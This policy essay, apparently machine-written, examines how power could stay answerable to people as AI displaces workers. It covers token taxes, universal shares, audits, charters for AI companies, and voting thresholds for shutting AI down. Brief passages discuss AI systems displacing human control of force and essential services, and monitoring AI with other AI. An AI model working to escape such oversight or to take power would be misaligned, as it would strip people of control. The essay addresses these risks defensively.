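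*Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an Axios follow-up republished by Ya Libnan, reported that people familiar with discussions at the company still described the belief as common. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because employees can hold beliefs their chief executive rejects. On 5 December, Williams went further, arguing that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and from clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, by contrast, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but wondered what democratic control would mean in practice.

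Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside AI companies. This is weak evidence about how common the view is, because it comes from one writer and the group is loosely defined.

Leaders of rival companies also spoke against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought everyone could have more agency in the future, but that this would probably require the whole industry to change course. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused rivals of repeating such slogans without making their products any different. These companies all compete for customers and political support, so their leaders have reasons to say that people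 will stay in charge, whether or not they believe it.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejected the silent consensus. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, called on the government to require reports on how much of the relevant work companies had automated. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, proposed using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems more capable than misaligned ones, so that the latter never became powerful enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that even a better path would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

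## What could keep power answerable to people?

Power is more likely to stay answerable to people if they have incomes that rulers can't easily withdraw, political influence that doesn't depend on their work, and real authority over the army and other vital functions. Proposals exist to protect each of these, some by guarding against rule by a few humans and others by guarding against displacement by AI. A measure that prevents one can make the other more likely. Few of the proposals had become law by December 2026.

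| Measure | Step it would interrupt | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Public revenue falls as wages disappear | Rule by a few, but weakly |
| Universal shares in AI companies | A few owners receive almost all income | Rule by a few |
| AI for legislatures and courts | The executive outgrows the bodies that check it | Rule by a few |
| AI advisers for citizens | Voters lose track of what powerful people are doing | Both, if the advisers are loyal |
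| Human authority over vital functions | AI systems come to control force and essential services | Displacement by AI |
| Limits on ownership | AI systems or AI companies accumulate property | Both |
| Public reports on automation | Power moves without anyone noticing | Both, if someone acts on the reports |

### Taxing the use of AI

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Lucas Irwin and two colleagues propose taxing tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of a word) that language models read and write. The AI company would pay a percentage of each customer's bill to the government of the country where the customer used the model.

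The tax would help replace revenue from wages. The paper quotes a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when owners receive 40% of income, but less than 10% when they receive 90%.

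Suppose the battery company replaces 1,000 office workers, who each earn $60,000 a year and pay a quarter of it in tax, with AI that costs $20 million a year. The government loses $15 million a year in tax. A 10% token tax would recover $2 million. A 21% tax on the company's extra profit would recover about $8 million more, unless the company moved the profit to a country with lower taxes. The token tax would need a rate of 75% to replace all the lost revenue by itself.

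Under the paper's design, however, the battery company would pay no token tax, because the tax covers only final consumption. A family that asked a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay it, but a company that replaced its travel department with the same chatbot would not. The exemption avoids discouraging investment in AI. It also preserves employers' tax advantage for choosing machines over people, which taxes on automation usually try to correct.

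AI companies could evade the tax by under-reporting tokens, especially the hidden ones that a model produces while it reasons. Under the paper's proposal, the cloud companies that run the models would compare the reported number with their own records. If they couldn't verify it, the AI company would pay a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. The paper acknowledges that the first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so for now a government would need the third, which AI companies would resist to protect their secrets. Firms that ran openly available models on their own computers could avoid all three checks.

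The paper argues that taxing tokens is better than taxing computation, because a tax on computation would raise half as much from the same text if a model became twice as efficient. But a tax set as a percentage of the price has a similar weakness, since its revenue would halve if competition halved the price of that text.

Small countries would also need the United States to tolerate the tax, since most leading AI companies are American. The US government threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. The paper suggests that willing countries adopt the tax together, which would make the tax harder to veto.

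In the United States, a bill would tax AI tokens to pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care if AI caused mass unemployment, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Several senators would tax data centres instead. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has drafted a tax on data centres' gross revenue without setting a rate, and Ruben Gallego proposes 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The politics are favourable, since voters supported limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Data centres are also harder to hide than tokens, but a tax on them would raise nothing for countries that use AI without hosting it.

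None of these taxes would give people more leverage over the government that spends the money. A state that relied on them could even become more exposed to the intelligence curse.

### Giving everyone a share

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes public ownership among its options without recommending any one of them. A government could, for example, require large AI companies to issue new shares to the public each year, equal to 1% of the existing ones. The public would own about 20% of each company after 22 years and half after 70. At 5% a year, it would own half after about 14 years. Existing owners would have to accept this or lose a political fight over it. They could still evade it by moving their best models to a new company that the rule didn't cover.

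A public fund could own the shares and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Such a dividend is therefore only as secure as people's influence over the government.

People would be less exposed to the government if they owned the shares themselves, but they might sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, though people with urgent bills might resent it.

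Universal shares would also give people little effective control if founders kept most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders have. If a government fund held votes in every AI company, whoever controlled the fund would gain a great deal of power. If 300 million people each held a few votes, hardly anyone would have a reason to study how to use them, unless something else did the studying for them.

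### AI for legislatures, courts and citizens

Legislatures and courts may need their own AI to check an executive that uses it. If a president's budget office had thousands of AI agents looking for ways to move money between programmes, a legislative committee with 30 human staff would miss most of what the agents did. With comparable AI, the committee could trace every payment and ask the office to explain the unusual ones.

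Giving the legislature its own AI would fit Dean Ball's proposal to balance powerful groups against each other. The legislature would need its own computers, budget and contracts, because a president who supplied its AI could weaken that AI or cut it off. Presidents would have to give up an advantage, and could evade the rule by keeping the best models secret for national security reasons. A June 2026 executive order lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developers agree (Newsday, 2026). Congress could demand the same early access for its own experts.

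Giving AI to every branch of government would protect people less from AI than from a president, because all the branches might rely on the same faulty model.

An AI adviser for each citizen could work like a lawyer. It could read a new rule, tell the citizen that it would cut their payments, draft their objection and find others in the same position. It could also recommend how to vote their shares. The law would have to make the adviser act in the citizen's interest, even if its supplier or the government wanted something else. The White House has ordered a chatbot for America.gov, a website for public services, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A government chatbot like this may help people claim a benefit, but it would not be enough, because nothing requires it to help them challenge the government.

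Companies that supply AI advisers could evade a duty of loyalty with bias too slight to prove. If one company supplied 40% of voters and its advisers moved 5% of them from one candidate to the other, 2% of all voters would switch and the margin would change by 4 points. Competition among suppliers would make this harder, as would regular tests with matched questions.

Officials could also ignore the advisers' work. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. If every citizen's adviser filed objections, officials would probably have an AI summarise them, and might read none themselves. Proof that each objection came from a real person would help, but could let a government identify its critics. Ball wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in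 many settings, but wants a human or organisation to answer for high-stakes actions that could harm bystanders.

### Keeping people in charge

The most direct protection against displacement by AI is to keep people in charge of essential services and of functions that can decide who rules, such as the army, the police and elections. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security describes a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier, in which commanders remain accountable for how they use AI.

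Holding someone accountable for a decision doesn't ensure that they can control it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target may be responsible for the result without having been able to change it. A stronger rule would also require enough time, independent information and a workable alternative if she refused. Military leaders would have to accept being slower than an enemy that had no such rule. They could evade the rule by keeping officers at their desks to approve whatever the computer recommends. Inspectors could check for this by inserting bad recommendations and counting how many the officers rejected.

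One way to limit ownership is to deny AI legal personality, which stops it from owning a factory but not from spending its owner's money. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed limits on AI companies as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, renewed every ten years. It could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and would have to stay out of fields such as banking and retail. Its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

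These limits could stop one company from controlling every stage of an automated economy. But the proposal is only a framework, and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill. It also does not define "AI company", so a retailer that built powerful models for its own use might claim not to be one.

Public reports on automation would be easier to introduce. They could show how much of an organisation's work AI does and how much of the AI's work people check. Both figures are needed to work out how much goes unchecked. Suppose AI does 20% of a company's work and people check half of it, so 10% of the company's work goes unchecked. If AI does 80% three years later and people check a quarter of it, 60% of the company's work goes unchecked, although the share of AI work that people check has only halved.

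Companies would have to publish figures that might alarm customers or help rivals. They could defeat the purpose by counting a glance at an AI-written summary as a check, so the reports should include how long reviewers spent on checks and how often they rejected something. Anthropic has published an index of automation, but voluntarily and by its own method. Government departments should report too, since a ministry can come to depend on AI as easily as a company can.

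### What the existing rules require

The strongest relevant US law on independent audits is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The act covers companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. From 2028, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they have complied. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

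The law takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protects employees who report serious dangers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

The law is much better suited to sudden disasters than to a gradual transfer of power. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An economy that slowly stopped needing people would never meet that definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law offers little protection against a president who used AI to gain power legally. Developers must send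 the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but the summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests.

The law's ownership rules have a similar gap. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. A company whose founders together controlled most of the votes might therefore not have to name anyone.

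The White House accord of September 2026 is nationwide but not binding. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no government auditor. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

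Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit it. Desai runs a business that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does have this gap. The Illinois law partly fills it, although developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

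Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could notice things that a yearly audit would miss, such as engineers approving code they hadn't read. But this is a voluntary commitment, and the evaluators might be unable to publish what they find, as happened to the METR researchers.

Stricter federal rules are possible. Members of both parties support bills that would make safety frameworks compulsory for developers of the most advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But different parties control Congress and the White House, so none of the bills is certain to pass.

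### When one safeguard weakens another

A government that could switch off every powerful AI system would be well placed to stop AI from taking power. But the officials who controlled the shutdown could also use it to threaten any company, newspaper or opposition party that relied on those systems.

Sharing the authority can reduce both dangers. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of wanting to use AI to seize power, and separately a 10% chance of failing to act in an emergency. The table compares rules for how many officials must agree before an order takes effect.

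| Who must agree | Chance that would-be usurpers can give an order by themselves | Chance that officials fail to stop dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| One official, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule is safer than a single official in both respects. A government could do better by requiring all five officials to agree before AI uses force, but only two to stop it. Officials would then fail to stop dangerous AI only about 0.05% of the time. But there would be an 8% chance that two would-be usurpers could shut down essential services, so this rule would suit weapons better than the power grid. These figures assume that the officials act independently, which they might not do if the president appointed five loyal friends.

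Other safeguards conflict in the same way. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware to catch companies that avoid the token tax by running their own models. A government could use the same system to find a protest movement's computers. If Jayapal's charters had existed when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept its terms, the company's critics in Congress could have threatened not to renew its charter.

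Spreading powerful AI widely makes rule by a few less likely, but nobody could recall a dangerous system once thousands of people had copies. Ball would limit collective control to a small category of serious risks and otherwise favour individuals and small organisations. Deciding what belongs in that category is hard, because a government that wanted more power would have a reason to expand it.

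### Is there a plan yet?

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They proposed some ways to slow or avert it but did not claim these were enough. A complete plan would have to protect people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at once. It would also have to work in competing countries and avoid handing control to a small group.

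Individual measures have become more specific since then, but no proposal meets that standard. The Illinois law is concrete but mostly concerns other dangers. The token tax has a clear mechanism, but it depends on audits that don't yet work and would protect revenue more than influence. Jayapal's framework is the broadest, but it doesn't define its most important term and covers only one country. Ball admits that his team has many more questions than answers.

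It may also ask for too much. Nobody had a complete plan for making industrial societies democratic. Workers won the vote, trade unions and public pensions separately, often after failures. Jedlička expects automation to provoke organised opposition again. A collection of partial measures might be enough this time too. But employers and governments needed workers then, so the comparison is encouraging only if people act while they are still needed.

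That makes the order of the measures important. The token-tax paper calls for the tax to be in place before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, but a later government could repeal it if people had no way to resist. Human control of the army and police should therefore come early, because it protects people's ability to defend every other measure. Public reports on automation would show how much time they had left. Universal shares could come later, provided people still had enough influence to insist on them.
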